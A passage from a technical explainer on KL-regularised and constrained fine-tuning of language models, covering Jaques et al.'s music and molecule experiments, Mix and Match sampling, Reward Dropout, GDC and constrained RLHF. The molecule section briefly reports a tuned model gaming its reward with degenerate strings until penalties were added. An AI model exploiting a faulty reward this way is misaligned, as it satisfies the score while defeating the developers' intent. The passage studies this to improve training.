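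The third, G-learning, modifies Ψ-learning so that the network learns only a correction to the base model, G(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) − log π₀(a | s). The policy is then proportional to π₀(a | s) · exp(G(s, a)), and the optimum is the same as in Ψ-learning.

After training, Jaques and colleagues sampled tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), because they considered the deterministic policy from Q-learning unsuitable for generating sequences. Sampling restores much of the variety, although the Q-values still come from a formula that contains a maximum.

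In the four-sentence example, "The soup" is followed either by "was", which can lead to A, C or D, or by "came", which leads only to B. At β = 0.5 and without discounting, sampling from the Q values still gives "was" a probability of 79%, compared with 87% under p*, because Q-learning values "was" by its best continuation alone. The share of praise is 59% instead of 65%. Sampling from the Q values is still far closer to p* than the deterministic policy is.

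### Melodies

For the music experiment, Jaques and colleagues pretrained a small network, with one layer of 100 cells, on melodies from 30,000 songs. Without further training, it tended to repeat the same note and wander without structure. The reward came from rules in a textbook on melodic composition, such as staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps, and introducing short motifs and repeating them. The reward function subtracted 100 points each time a note was repeated excessively, but added only 3 points at the end for a melody with a single highest or lowest note. All three algorithms used β = 0.5. The results below come from 100,000 melodies per model.

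| | Base model | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

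The heavily rewarded rules improved most, and the unique highest note, with its 3 points, became rarer.

Another model was trained on the music rules alone, with no term for the base model. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the base model, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as choosing at random among the 38 available actions. The other three models stayed closer to the base model. G-learning stayed closest, but earned slightly less reward.

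To find out whether the melodies sounded better, Jaques and colleagues collected 192 ratings from online workers, who compared pairs of melodies. The workers rated all three tuned models significantly above the base model, and Q and Ψ above G. They rated Q and Ψ about equally.

The experiment therefore supports keeping a term for the base model, but it doesn't show that the entropy term improved the music. Q and Ψ probably tied for two reasons. Sampling from the Q values had already restored much of the missing randomness, and the discount was so strong (γ = 0.5) that a reward eight notes ahead counted for only 0.4% of its value. With later rewards counting for so little, it hardly matters whether the algorithm takes a maximum over later tokens or the log of a sum. In addition, the theory predicts the clearest difference in variety between samples, while the reported measures cover rule-following,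 likelihood and listeners' preferences.

The objectives for Ψ and G have the same optimum, so the gap between the two methods must come from training. Jaques and colleagues point out that the G policy multiplies the network's output directly by the base model's probabilities, and that the base model strongly favours repeated notes.

### Molecules

The same approach can generate molecules, because a standard notation called SMILES represents each molecule as a string of characters. Creatine, for example, is CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N. Fewer than a third of the strings from the pretrained network described a valid molecule. Jaques and colleagues rewarded validity, ease of synthesis, a general drug-likeness score, and logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid compared with water. They chose Ψ-learning for this task, although the results column is labelled Q.

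| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Average logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Average penalty for difficult synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Average drug-likeness | 0.678 | 0.417 |

Drug-likeness fell, even though it was part of the reward. The tuned model wrote simpler molecules with more carbon, which are more often valid and score well on logP and ease of synthesis. During development, it had also earned reward in cruder ways, such as producing the one-letter string N again and again, or long carbon chains with an unrealistically high logP. The researchers had to add penalties for very short strings and long carbon chains.

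The KL penalty gave little protection here because carbon is very common under the base model. A policy can exploit a faulty reward with only a small penalty if the base model already gives high probability to the texts that exploit it. The penalty is more useful against strings that the base model would almost never produce.

### Sampling from a score instead of maximising it

Many systems for controlled generation add log π₀(x) to an attribute score without any explicit entropy term. This doesn't cause collapse if the program samples from the combined score instead of maximising it. Take

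s(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β

Searching for the text with the highest s(x) gives the likelihood-bonus optimum. Sampling texts with probability proportional to exp(s(x)) gives p*, because exp(s(x)) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Sampling provides the variety that the entropy term provides during training.

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, used this approach to control text without training a new generator. They define an energy for each text, which is a weighted sum of scores from separate models, and sample texts with a probability proportional to exp(−energy). For sentiment control, the energy is

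E(x) = E_fluency(x) − α · log P(a | x)

The second term comes from a sentiment classifier, and α sets its weight. The fluency term comes from BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. BERT doesn't assign an ordinary probability to a whole text, so its score is only a stand-in for −log π₀(x).

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can sample from this distribution without computing its normalising constant. It starts with some text x, proposes a changed text x′, and accepts the change with probability

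min{1, [p(x′) · q(x | x′)] / [p(x) · q(x′ | x)]}

At each step, *Mix and Match* hides one token of the current text x at a random position and draws a replacement from BERT to form a proposal x′. It accepts x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)q(x | x′) / [p(x)q(x′ | x)]), where p is the target distribution and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise it keeps x and tries again. The normalising constant of p cancels because p appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

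The four-sentence example shows why this preserves variety. Suppose β = 0.5 and the algorithm always proposes one of the other three sentences at random. It accepts every proposed move from A to C, because C has the higher score. It accepts a proposed move from C to A with probability 0.50/1.11, or 45%. C is 2.2 times as probable as A under p*, so once the chain has settled, moves in the two directions are equally frequent and the proportions stay constant. A program that maximised the score would never accept the move from C to A.

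The acceptance formula printed in *Mix and Match* has the same proposal probability in the numerator and the denominator, so it would cancel. This is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text describes the standard rule. A program that followed the printed formula would count BERT's probabilities twice, once in the proposals and once in the energy.

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared their method with the gradient-based steering of Dathathri and colleagues on 14 prompts and three text lengths. A sentiment classifier that neither method had used gave these results:

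| Length in tokens | Mix and Match: intended sentiment | Dathathri and colleagues: intended sentiment | Human preference for Mix and Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 65.1% | 58.0% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 65.9% | 57.6% | 62.9% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 60.7% | 46.7% |

Mix and Match had a success rate of about 94% to 96% when measured with the classifier used in its energy, far higher than when measured with an outside classifier. Sampling from the right distribution doesn't correct a faulty attribute score.

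The results also show that likelihood can be a poor measure of quality. On the 50-token texts, the older method had a perplexity of 29 under GPT-2, against 122 for Mix and Match. Lower perplexity means more probable text, so by this measure the older method was much more fluent, yet its samples included "the movie, which is currently only the third the the the". Repetition can be highly probable under a language model. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that such measures give better scores to text from a related model, and the older method generates with GPT-2.

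The Mix and Match sampler took 8 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 16 for the method of Dathathri and colleagues and 0.4 for FUDGE, which reweights each next token with a classifier. Another limitation is that Metropolis–Hastings is guaranteed to sample from the right distribution only in the long run. Mix and Match makes 8 to 15 passes over each text, which may not be enough, especially for longer texts.

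An incorrect sampler might happen to produce better text, so whether correct sampling helps in practice has to be tested. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) showed that three earlier samplers, which use gradients to find promising changes, do not converge to their intended distributions for real language models. They then used the Metropolis–Hastings rule to build samplers that do, and tested them by generating restaurant reviews with a requested type of food, 140 for each method.

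| Method | Requested food type | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 12% | 5.10 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.59 |
| MuCoLa (incorrect sampler) | 58% | 33.09 |
| SVS (incorrect sampler) | 92% | 13.90 |
| Best correct sampler | 99% | 5.17 |

The best correct sampler followed the request almost every time, and its perplexity was close to that of ordinary GPT-2 text. Its ratio of distinct words to total words was half as high, though some drop is expected when every review has to mention one kind of food. The sample is small, but it supports the view that the samplers, rather than the combined score, caused part of the fluency problem in earlier work.

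### Reward Dropout

*Reward Dropout Improves Control* (Lee and Lim, 2023) treats reward and likelihood under the base model as two competing objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making the other worse. The paper uses Pareto optimality to analyse the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, and proposes a method for improving both reward and likelihood.

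The base model generates a batch of texts, and a classifier gives each one a reward between 0 and 1. Reward Dropout then sets the lowest 80%, 90% or 95% of the rewards in the batch to zero. The update raises the probability of the remaining texts under the policy. With batches of 256 and a dropout rate of 95%, about 13 texts per batch affect the update.

The update has no KL term. The policy stays near the base model because all the training texts come from the base model, so the procedure resembles supervised fine-tuning on the base model's highest-scoring samples.

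Lee and Lim tested it with GPT-2 on five kinds of attribute. With ordinary random sampling of tokens (stochastic decoding), the average rewards at the end of training were:

| Attribute | No dropout | Random 95% dropped | Lowest 95% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.854 |
| Politeness | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.971 |
| Toxicity | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.785 |
| Emotion | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.192 |
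| Topic | 0.489 | 0.492 | 0.777 |

The middle column is a useful control because it shows that dropping rewards at random made almost no difference. The gain therefore came from which texts remained, not from having fewer of them. The main weakness is that the same classifier supplied both the training rewards and these scores. In a survey, 17 people correctly identified the intended sentiment or topic more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the method did control the text. The table doesn't measure likelihood, the other objective, for which Lee and Lim rely on training curves.

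### The missing normalising constant

The theorems that accompany the method have serious problems, though the method's results don't depend on them. Lee and Lim start from the correct optimum, π₀(x) · exp(R(x))/Z, where R is the reward, but then set Z = 1, calling this a necessary condition for the objective to have a minimum. The condition isn't necessary, because the optimum exists for any finite Z.

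The assumption also conflicts with their rewards. Z is the average of exp(R(x)) over texts from the base model. If R lies between 0 and 1, exp(R(x)) is never below 1, so Z can equal 1 only if the reward is zero for every text the base model can produce. In the four-sentence example with β = 1, Z is 1.34.

The first theorem claims that the expected reward can't exceed the divergence from the base model:

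E[R] ≤ KL(π‖π₀)

The base model itself is a counterexample. It earns an expected reward of 0.2 in the example, and its divergence from itself is 0. Restoring the constant gives the correct bound:

E[R] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log Z

This follows from the result that the penalised objective can't exceed log Z when β = 1. For the base model, the inequality is 0.2 ≤ 0.30, and only p* reaches equality.

Lee and Lim conclude from their version of the bound that maximising reward requires the policy to move as far from the base model as possible. Even the correct bound doesn't imply this, because it only limits how much reward a policy can get at a given divergence. For example, a policy that always produces "The soup came late." has a divergence of 1.20 and gets no reward.

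The second theorem claims that every text from the optimal policy satisfies

R(x) = −log π₀(x)

The proof assumes that the entropy of the optimal policy is zero, which would make the policy deterministic. That is true of a likelihood bonus but not of a KL penalty. In the example, the entropy of p* at β = 1 is 1.30, which is even higher than the base model's 1.14. The correct relation is

R(x) = log p*(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z

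A second proof in the preprint derives nearly this equation, but then drops the policy's log-probability as irrelevant to the relation between reward and likelihood, even though it varies from text to text. The claimed relation also can't hold for ordinary language. If rewards are at most 1, every text from the optimal policy would need a base probability of at least 1/e (about 37%), and no more than two texts can have a probability that high.

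The third theorem, meant to justify the dropout, states that a policy is sure to improve if E[R] + E[log π₀(x)] is positive. With rewards of at most 1, this again requires texts with a base probability above 37%. No policy in the example meets this condition. Dropout also makes it harder to meet, because replacing positive rewards with zeros can only lower the average reward. The more natural explanation for the method's success is that it trains the policy on better texts.

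### Likelihood or divergence as the second objective

The published version, *Towards Pareto-Efficient RLHF* (Lee and Lim, 2024), allows rewards of any size instead of bounding them, and leaves out the claim that R(x) = −log π₀(x). Its new condition for improvement is that R(x) + log π₀(x) is positive for every text. This condition depends on where the reward's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every reward might satisfy the condition but would leave p* unchanged.

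For training to stop, R(x) + log π₀(x) − log π(x) only has to be the same for every text, as it is at p*. Lee and Lim argue that it must be zero, so their new condition again comes from a missing constant.

The new algorithm adds log π₀(x) to the reward explicitly and omits the entropy term, so it uses a likelihood bonus. Lee and Lim tested it with a GPT-2 policy and a larger base model, OPT-6.7B. They measured the sum of the reward and the likelihood under the base model. Dropping the lowest 80% of scores raised this sum from 0.644 to 0.938 for negative sentiment, and from 0.545 to 0.782 for world news. For harmlessness, a less explicit attribute, the reward improved slightly.

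They blame the entropy term for cases in which reward and likelihood both fell during training without dropout. Jaques and colleagues had regarded it as a benefit because it keeps the samples varied. The sum of reward and likelihood can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure variety. In the four-sentence example, always producing C scores 1.15 on this sum, while p* at β = 1 scores 0.71.

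The choice of second objective changes which policies are Pareto optimal. At β = 1, p* produces praise 40% of the time, and its texts have an average base probability of 0.30. A policy that produces only A and C, with the same share of praise, averages 0.36. It earns the same reward with a higher likelihood, so p* isn't Pareto optimal for reward and likelihood, contrary to the 2023 preprint.

It is Pareto optimal for reward and KL divergence. The corrected bound, with the weight β put back, is

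E[R] ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β · log Z

and p* reaches it exactly. No policy with the same or a smaller divergence can therefore earn a higher expected reward. Varying β traces out the best available trade-offs between the two. In the example, a divergence of 0.11 allows at most 40% praise, and 0.47 allows at most 65%.

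## Constraints in place of a penalty: generation with distributional control

With a KL penalty, a developer picks β and then finds out what share of generated texts have the wanted attribute. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) instead have the developer specify that share, and an algorithm works out how strongly to reweight the base model. Their method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), leads to the same family of target distributions as the KL penalty. It also handles requests that are hard to express as a reward, for example that half of the biographies a model writes should be about women.

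### From a required share to a target distribution

A feature φ(x) assigns a number to each text, such as 1 if it mentions sport and 0 if it doesn't. A constraint fixes the average of the feature over everything the model writes:

E[φ(x)] = m

If m is 1, every text has to mention sport. This is a pointwise constraint, because a single text without sport breaks it. If m is 0.5, the constraint is distributional. It concerns the proportion of texts that mention sport, so one text isn't enough to tell whether the model meets it.

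Many distributions usually satisfy a given constraint. GDC selects the one with the smallest divergence KL(p‖π₀) from the base model, so the output changes no more than the constraint requires. This generalises the maximum entropy principle that E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which covers the case of a uniform base distribution. The solution is

p*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)) / Z

where the multiplier λ is the number that makes the average of φ equal to m, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With several constraints, the exponent becomes λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …, with one multiplier for each. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family.

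Khalifa and colleagues take the result from information theory. For a finite multiplier, the proof is short. Let p be any distribution that satisfies the constraint. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of the divergence gives

KL(p‖π₀) = KL(p‖p*) + E[log p*(x) − log π₀(x)], with x drawn from p

The difference inside the expectation is λφ(x) − log Z. Its average under p is λm − log Z. Its average under p* is the same, because both distributions give φ the average m, and under p* this average is KL(p*‖π₀). Therefore

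KL(p‖π₀) = KL(p‖p*) + KL(p*‖π₀)

The term KL(p‖p*) is 0 only if p equals p*, so every other solution lies further from the base model.

Suppose half of the output in the four-sentence example should be praise. The base model writes praise 20% of the time, so the praise sentences need four times their old weight relative to the complaints, and λ is log 4, or about 1.39. Under the resulting distribution p*, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.125, and the divergence from the base model is 0.22. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time also satisfies the constraint, but its divergence from the base model is 0.60. This is the sum of 0.22, the minimum for any policy that satisfies the constraint, and 0.38, the policy's divergence from p*.

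### The same family as the KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective has the optimum π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z. If the reward is the feature, this is the GDC solution with

λ = 1/β

so the 50% target corresponds to β = 1/log 4, or about 0.72. In one problem the developer fixes β and the share follows, and in the other the developer fixes the share and λ follows. For a feature that is 0 or 1, and that the base model's texts have with frequency f, the multiplier satisfies

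exp(λ) = [m/(1 − m)] · [(1 − f)/f]

which is the odds of the attribute under the target divided by its odds under the base model. Raising the share of female biographies from 7.4% to 50%, as in one of the GDC experiments, takes a multiplier of 2.53, equivalent to a β of 0.40. The same β would raise praise in the soup example from 20% to 76%. A negative multiplier makes a property rarer.

No finite multiplier satisfies a pointwise constraint, because the exponential never reaches zero. The solution is then a hard filter. Let b(x) be 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't:

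p*(x) = π₀(x) · b(x) / Z

Here Z is the share of the base model's texts that pass the filter. The filtered distribution is also the limit of the penalised optimum as β goes to 0. Khalifa and colleagues point out that for every positive β, the penalised optimum gives some probability to texts that break the constraint. This probability is negligible when the attribute is common and β is small.

A reward that depends only on the text can't directly specify that 50% of biographies should be about women. Rewarding each biography of a woman leads to a model that writes only about women if there is no penalty. Adding a penalty makes the share depend on how often the base model already wrote about women. The multiplier λ accounts for this because it is computed from the whole distribution. Once λ is known, λφ(x) can serve as an ordinary reward with β = 1.

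Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward maximisation can't define distributional constraints. In his later thesis, Korbak says only that it can't do so easily. He mentions the workaround of rewarding under-represented texts and stopping training once the balance is right, but objects that this doesn't extend easily to several constraints. A single run would have to reach all the required shares at the same moment.

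### Estimating the multipliers

For real models, the base frequencies and their overlaps are unknown, so GDC estimates the multipliers by importance sampling. A program draws N texts from the base model, gives each the weight exp(λ · φ(x)), and computes the weighted average of the feature:

estimated average = Σ exp(λ · φ(xⱼ)) · φ(xⱼ) / Σ exp(λ · φ(xⱼ))

This estimates the average under the target with multiplier λ without sampling from it. If 200 of 1,000 soup sentences are praise, the estimated share of praise is 200 · exp(λ) / (200 · exp(λ) + 800), which reaches 50% at λ = log 4. The same texts are reused for every trial value of λ, and gradient descent adjusts all multipliers together until the averages are close to the required ones.

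Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples and stopped when the sum of the squared errors fell below 0.01. For a single constraint of 50%, a target distribution with a share of just over 40% would meet this tolerance. Rare combinations of properties are also hard to estimate. The base model in their biography experiments wrote about scientists 1.2% of the time and about women 7.4% of the time. If these properties were independent, only about 18 of the 20,000 samples would be biographies of female scientists, too few for a reliable estimate.

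A developer can also add constraints later. Khalifa and colleagues prove that starting from the old target instead of the base model leads to the same final distribution, provided the old constraints remain in force. They also say the old multipliers can be reused directly, but this isn't true in general. Suppose half of the soup sentences must be praise, and a new constraint limits "The soup was good." to 10% of the output. "The soup was a joy." must then make up 40%, which raises the multiplier for praise from log 4 to log 12.8. When features are correlated, the multipliers have to change together, though the old values can still be good starting points.

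### Training towards the target

GDC can't sample texts directly from p*, so it trains a policy π to imitate p* using distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises KL(p*‖π). This is the forward KL, whose expectation is over texts from the target p*. Its gradient would be easy to estimate if samples from p* were available, because minimising it would then be ordinary supervised training on those samples.

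Importance sampling fills this gap as well. Write P(x) for the target without its normalising constant, so that P(x) = Z · p*(x). The program draws texts from some model q that it can sample from, and changes the policy's weights in the direction

[P(x)/q(x)] · ∇log π(x)

for each text. The unknown Z only rescales the step. At the start, q is the base model, so with a hard filter the ratio is 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the rest. The first updates are therefore supervised training on the base model's own successful texts.

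For a rare word this is slow, because almost every sample is wasted. GDC therefore estimates KL(p*‖π) from the same samples and replaces q with the current policy whenever, by this estimate, the policy has come closer to the target. As the policy produces the word more often, fewer samples are wasted. Khalifa and colleagues compared this adaptive version with a fixed q on three words of different rarity, with three random seeds each. The adaptive version converged faster, especially for rarer words.

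If q is the policy itself, the average update is

E[(P(x)/π(x)) · ∇log π(x)]

which looks like the policy gradient of reinforcement learning with P(x)/π(x) as the reward. However, as Korbak and colleagues explain, DPG doesn't maximise the average of this quantity. That would be pointless, because the average is the same for every policy that can produce all the texts in the target:

E[P(x)/π(x)] = Σ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σ P(x) = Z

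The apparent reward of a text depends on the policy's weights, so the gradient of the average reward has a first term that treats the reward as fixed and a second term for the change in the reward. For the KL penalty, the second term averages to 0, so a program can leave it out. For P(x)/π(x), the second term exactly cancels the first. DPG deliberately uses only the first term, which is the gradient of a different objective, the policy's fit to the target.

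### Seventeen pointwise tasks

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Nine of the tasks required a particular word in every text, with words ranging from "US" (in 0.7% of the base model's texts) to "amusing" (in 0.006%). Four more required at least one word from a topic list, and another four required a classifier to recognise a sentiment or a clickbait style. They compared GDC with three methods:

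- REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for texts that satisfy the constraint and no term for the base model.
- REINFORCE with π₀(x) · b(x) as the reward.
- The method of Ziegler and colleagues, with the 0-or-1 reward, a KL penalty and PPO.

REINFORCE satisfied the constraints quickly but moved very far from GPT-2. When the constraint was very positive sentiment, it wrote strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance product". The second version used the unnormalised target itself as a reward. Maximising its average favours the single most probable text that passes the filter, much as a likelihood bonus does, so the outputs were often fluent but nearly identical. The following counts come from 10,000 samples per method for very positive sentiment:

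| Method | Copies of the sentences shown |
|---|---|
| GDC | 1 each |
| REINFORCE | 1 each, with words repeated inside the sentence |
| REINFORCE on π₀ · b | 10,000 of one sentence |
| KL penalty | 4,418 of one sentence and 3,560 of another |

With π₀ · b as the reward, every sample was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" It was also the most frequent sentence with the KL penalty. Measures of repetition within a text don't detect this kind of collapse, so Khalifa and colleagues also measured how much different samples resemble one another.

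Averaged over the 17 tasks, the method with the KL penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than GDC. GDC's texts were more varied, its training was more stable, and it stayed closest to GPT-2. The KL-penalty method lost variety between samples in 5 of the 17 tasks. GDC also came closest to p* as measured by KL(p*‖π), which is less surprising because only GDC is trained to minimise that quantity.

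GDC's average constraint satisfaction was below 100%, even though every text in its target distribution satisfies the constraint. To find out why, Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them with ordinary supervised learning. When the model predicted held-out texts best, only 56% of its samples contained the word. Further training raised the share, but the model began to memorise its training texts. The difficulty therefore isn't specific to DPG. Forward KL also penalises such failures only lightly. If 56% of a policy's texts contained the word, and those texts followed the target's proportions exactly, KL(p*‖π) would be only log(1/0.56), or 0.58.

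Khalifa and colleagues also compared GDC with two of the older methods on sentiment, using 500 continuations of short openings such as "The pizza". They ran CTRL, the model with control codes, with both the other methods' sampling settings and those its developers recommend.

| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity | Negative texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDC | 56% | 13.5 | 51% | 13.6 |
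| Dathathri and colleagues | 52% | 29.3 | 14% | 27.7 |
| CTRL, shared settings | 28% | 76.5 | 16% | 82.1 |
| CTRL, recommended settings | 78% | 26.8 | 44% | 28.5 |

GDC has a clear advantage on negative sentiment, but CTRL with its recommended settings does better on positive sentiment. The perplexities are computed with GPT-2 small, the architecture that GDC fine-tunes, which favours GDC on this measure.

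### How far the comparison depends on β

Khalifa and colleagues list the same KL-penalty settings for all tasks, with a starting β of 0.2 and a target divergence of 6. The program adjusts β during training to bring KL(π‖π₀) towards that target. The formulas above show that one setting can't suit all the words. For each word, the table gives the share of texts containing it at the optimum for β = 0.2, the β at which the share at the optimum reaches 50%, and the smallest divergence from the base model at which every text can contain it.

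| Word | Base frequency | Share at β = 0.2 | β for a share of 50% | Divergence for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.7% | 51% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Canada | 0.2% | 23% | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| Paris | 0.05% | 7% | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| Wikileaks | 0.008% | 1% | 0.11 | 9.4 |

At the starting β, a perfectly trained policy would mention Wikileaks in about one text in 85. For seven of the nine words, a divergence of 6 is also too small for full success. Adjusting β should still have helped, because a policy with a divergence of 6 can include Wikileaks in up to 70% of its texts. Yet none of the displayed samples from the KL-penalty method contain the word, while all of GDC's do.

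Part of the reason may be the number of texts each method saw. The batch size was 256 for the KL-penalty method and 2,048 for GDC, and both trained for the same number of steps. At its base frequency, "Wikileaks" appears about once in 49 batches of 256 texts, so the KL-penalty policy would rarely receive a reward to learn from. If each step used one batch, GDC had eight times as many texts to learn from. A fairer test would tune β for each task and give both methods the same number of samples.

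The repeated sentences must instead come from the training process. With a 0-or-1 reward, the penalised optimum keeps all texts that satisfy the constraint in the same relative proportions as in the base model, whatever the value of β. Two sentences could make up four fifths of its output only if the base model's very positive texts were already that repetitive, and GDC's samples, which approximate the same proportions, suggest that they aren't. The comparison is good evidence that GDC trained more reliably than this implementation of PPO, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty has a less varied optimum.

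### Biographies

For distributional constraints, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies that this model wrote were about women. They then applied GDC to the model with six sets of constraints:

| Constraint | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women only** | | | |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| **Four professions together** | | | |
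| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| **Women and sports** | | | |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| **Women and art** | | | |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| **Women and business** | | | |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
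| **Women and science** | | | |
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share moved in the right direction or stayed close to its target, but the share of women fell well short of 50% each time. Some of this shortfall may come from the target distribution itself. If the search for the multiplier approached 50% from below, the tolerance would have let it stop just above 40%, and 36.7% is much closer to 40% than to 50%. But the tolerance can't explain the 20-point gap for science in the second experiment.

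That experiment was also harder than it looks, because the four required shares add up to 100%. More than half of the original output fell outside the four categories. The required shares leave room for those biographies only if some others count in two categories, such as a biography of a singer who became a politician.

Simple detectors classified the biographies. They used the proportion of pronouns that were "she", "her", "hers" or "herself" to identify female biographies, and word lists to identify professions. "Student" counted as science, and "king" as business and politics. The results therefore show control over these features, and a reader might classify some of the biographies differently. Requiring 50% female biographies overall also allows nearly all actors to be female and nearly all scientists male. The last four experiments prevent this for one profession at a time, but balancing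 all professions would need a separate constraint for each.

### A baseline for the distributional policy gradient

DPG estimates its gradient from random samples, and the estimates vary greatly from batch to batch. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from each text's reward. This makes the estimates less noisy without changing their average. Korbak and colleagues applied the technique to DPG in 2022 and called the result GDC++.

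The average of P(x)/π(x) is Z for every policy, so the baseline is simply Z. In reinforcement learning, the average reward changes after every update and needs a new estimate, whereas here all the samples since the start of training can contribute to one estimate. With q equal to the policy, the weight of a text becomes

P(x)/π(x) − Z = Z · (p*(x)/π(x) − 1)

The weight is positive if the policy gives the text less probability than the target does, and negative if it gives more. Once the policy equals the target, every weight is 0. Without the baseline, every weight would be Z, and the updates would cancel only on average, so they would remain noisy. With a hard filter, a text that breaks the constraint has a weight of 0 without the baseline and −Z with it, so the baseline lets the policy learn to avoid such texts. If the samples come from a separate model q, the baseline must be changed to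 Z · π(x)/q(x).

Korbak and colleagues tested GDC++ on ten tasks: six pointwise constraints, two sets of distributional constraints and two mixtures. It satisfied the constraints slightly better than GDC while staying closer to both the target and the base model. The difference was largest with small batches. To include "amazing" in half of its texts, GDC++ needed about 1 million samples with a batch size of 256 and about 4 million with a batch size of 2,048. GDC, which lacks the baseline, never reached 50% with the smaller batch size. For GDC++, the smaller batches required fewer samples but more updates, about 3,900 compared with about 2,000.

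### Constraints in RLHF

GDC in this form generates text without a prompt. In his thesis, Korbak extends DPG to models that respond to one, for translation, summarisation and code. Constraints entered RLHF by a different route, which keeps reinforcement learning and the KL penalty and adds a limit on a second score. If c(x) is the cost of a text, such as its harmfulness, and d is the highest acceptable average, the problem is to

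maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀) subject to E[c(x)] ≤ d

If some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the optimum has the familiar form with one more multiplier:

p*(x) = π₀(x) · exp((r(x) − λ · c(x))/β) / Z

The multiplier is 0 if the unconstrained optimum already stays within the limit. Otherwise it takes the value at which the average cost equals d. In the four-sentence example at β = 0.5, suppose a restaurant finds "The soup was a joy." exaggerated and wants it in at most 5% of texts. The penalised optimum produces it 16% of the time. A multiplier of 0.65 lowers this to 5% and leaves the other three sentences in their previous proportions, so the share of praise falls from 65% to 60%. With a limit of 20%, the multiplier would be 0 and the distribution would stay the same.

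A developer could reach the same distribution by subtracting 0.65 · c(x) from the reward, but would have to know the coefficient 0.65 in advance. Constrained RLHF adjusts the coefficient, λ, during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it, though never below 0, while the average cost is under the limit.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators judged the two separately, so they didn't have to weigh one against the other, and the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A limit on the average cost requires a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. Annotators therefore also marked whether each reply was harmful, and the researchers used these labels in training to place the boundary between safe and harmful replies at a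 cost of 0.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrained the rewards. They combined several reward models and, for each one, looked for the score beyond which further increases no longer went with better text. Constraints then kept each score from rising past that point, and the multipliers replaced fixed weights for combining the models. Capping the reward addresses over-optimisation more directly than a KL penalty, which acts through the distance from the base model. But finding the right cap requires a measure of quality other than the reward model.

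Like distributional constraints in general, a limit on an average also guarantees little about any single text. If half of the replies have a cost of −5 and the other half a cost of 4, the average is −0.5 and satisfies a limit of 0, although half of the replies are harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation and replace the limit on the overall average with one for every prompt, which is closer to a pointwise constraint.

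In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues note that methods which update the policy and the multiplier together often fail to converge. Their method alternates between training the policy for a given multiplier and updating the multiplier. They prove that it can approach the best constrained policy to within a gap that depends on what the network can represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), addresses uncertainty in the estimated cost. They train the model under a stricter limit than the actual one, then test whether it meets the actual limit with high statistical confidence. The test guards against an unlucky sample of replies, but it can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

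## From a sentiment classifier to human preferences: Ziegler et al. and DPO

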